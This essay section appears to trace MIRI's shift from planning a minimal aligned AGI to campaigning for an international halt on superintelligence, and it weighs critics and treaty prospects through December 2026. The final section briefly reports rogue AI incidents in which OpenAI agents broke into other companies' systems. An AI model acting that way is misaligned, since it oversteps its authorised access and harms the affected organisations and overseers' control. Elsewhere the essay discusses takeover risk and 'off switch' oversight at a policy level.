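In 2017, while MIRI was describing its ideal project, it was also starting research that it hoped would make such a project possible. MIRI wanted to find foundations for AI that people could understand and align, without relying on the gradient descent that trains today's neural networks. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that this research had "largely failed". Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. It had also gone too slowly for the time they thought was left before AGI. In a reply below *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee called the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet but said it had produced essentially nothing.

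In 2022 MIRI's researchers still defended the idea of a limited first system. When *Six Dimensions* came out, Vanessa Kosoy suggested that coherent extrapolated volition might be easier to build than an AI that puts a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. She argued that an agent's utility function is a natural mathematical concept, while what counts as "undesirable" is very complex. Yudkowsky replied that people don't have a known utility function, so designers would have to work out what people want in situations far stranger than any in the training data. He thought this was much harder than training a system to accept correction.

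Bensinger was less sure of that, and allowed that Kosoy might be right about which was harder. But he didn't believe anyone could get coherent extrapolated volition running within a few years of learning how to build AGI, and he thought somebody else would have destroyed the world by then. This defence of the limited system depends on time being short. If governments could stop all the other projects, people would have time to attempt either design, or could choose to build neither.

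During 2023 MIRI decided to try to bring that about. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected. In a poll that autumn, its researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. The public and politicians also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should indefinitely stop all large new training runs worldwide, under an international agreement they were prepared to enforce.

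MIRI made such an agreement its first objective, supported it with public communication, and expected research to take a lower priority than either. If governments weren't ready to halt AI, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive that year, thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other known plan was even less likely to. His colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities. She thought MIRI's real advantage was in research, and that technical work on safety standards would persuade officials better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

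A moratorium that held would still be a pivotal act by Arbital's definition, since it would drastically raise the chance of a good outcome. But governments would carry it out, using inspectors and laws, and wouldn't need an AGI first. Yudkowsky had argued that if people could stop the danger unaided, they would already have done so. In its new plan, MIRI treats the obstacle as a lack of political will, which can change.

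A halt would also require less of governments than the worldwide project he had warned against in 2017. Leaders he wouldn't trust to command an AGI might still be able to stop one another from building one. Enforcing a halt would give officials a lot of power over computing, which they could abuse. But nobody would have a superhuman system ready to carry out their orders, so the moral hazard would be closer to that of existing police forces and armies.

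### The book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an immediate bestseller in September 2025. A year later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote that the original book's admirers included Yoshua Bengio, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and that a member of Congress had held it up in the chamber. The MIRI employee who called the later research push fruitless considered the book a clear success.

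In a review for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier pointed out that Yudkowsky had developed his ideas when he expected programmers to write an AI by hand, and that he had long doubted neural networks. AI then developed very differently, but MIRI's conclusions stayed the same. She suggested that systems trained on human writing might also pick up human values.

The employee replied that the type of AI had never been essential to the argument. If aligning a machine is hard even when its builders understand every part, it must be harder when they train it and don't know how it works. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't fully address Collier's point about human writing, because a system that learns from people may start closer to their values than one built from scratch. How close it stays as it becomes more capable is an empirical question that neither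 an argument from 2008 nor good behaviour in today's models can settle.

### What remains of the 2017 chain

MIRI's later publications keep the beginning of the chain, the future people want and the time they need to reach it. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) predicted human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, but said a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by MIRI's governance team, would delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely. As the word "premature" suggests, the team wasn't proposing a permanent ban. MIRI had earlier said that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy.

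MIRI's aim is still to end the acute risk period and give people time to prepare for a good long-run future, but it no longer proposes building an AGI to do this. In 2017, a careful project was supposed to build a minimal aligned AGI and use it to develop the technology that would end the danger. The draft agreement describes a halt as "the only acceptable mitigation" for the risks of misalignment and AI takeover. That leaves no role for a company that races to build an AGI first, even if the system is limited and the company has good intentions.

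MIRI had wanted developers to understand their system thoroughly before they used it. By 2023 it wanted the halt to last until people's understanding of AI had changed drastically and they could keep such systems away from malicious or careless users. These conditions are close to the understanding and security requirements behind the steps MIRI had discarded, but now the whole world would have to meet them before a moratorium could end. Officials may find it hard to judge when that has happened. Partly for this reason, Soares suggested using the time to develop brain emulation or more intelligent people, where success would be easier to recognise. He and Yudkowsky thought that people at their present level of ability shouldn't be trying to solve alignment at all. Uploading researchers had been Yudkowsky's best example of what a task-directed AGI could do, and under the new proposal people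 would attempt it without one.

MIRI no longer centres its work on the last step, steering researchers towards designs that are easier to understand. In its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) described its governance strategy as working out in detail how to halt superintelligence and discussing this with policymakers. MIRI (2025) reported in its newsletter that its staff were spending more and more time on these conversations in Washington, and that Bourgon had just testified to the Canadian House of Commons. Bourgon also argued for an international agreement in Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), which discussed the power a superintelligence would give to whoever controlled it.

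The new plan depends on countries joining a treaty and then complying with it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that a government which understood the danger would want a treaty out of fear for its own survival. It notes that even North Korea, which broke international law to develop nuclear weapons, has never used them against its enemies. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI treaty would forbid countries to build something, and North Korea did build its weapons. The example helps only if leaders come to believe that building a superintelligence is as suicidal as starting a nuclear war. MIRI is campaigning publicly to convince them of this, so its plan now relies on persuasion instead of a technical breakthrough.

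### International agreement in December 2026

The events of 2026 have made persuasion easier. In a post on the state of the debate, MIRI mentioned a series of rogue AI incidents, some involving the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems, and calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. In a memo updated on 13 October, MIRI also collected statements by the Chinese government and concluded that China had signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. That is encouraging, but a government willing to discuss rules for AI may still be unwilling to stop developing it.

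World leaders spoke at the United Nations in September about restraining the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions to follow. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The news site Forkast reported before the November elections that the bill had no cosponsors, and described existing international frameworks as non-binding. As of December 2026, no international agreement requires any country to stop developing superintelligence.
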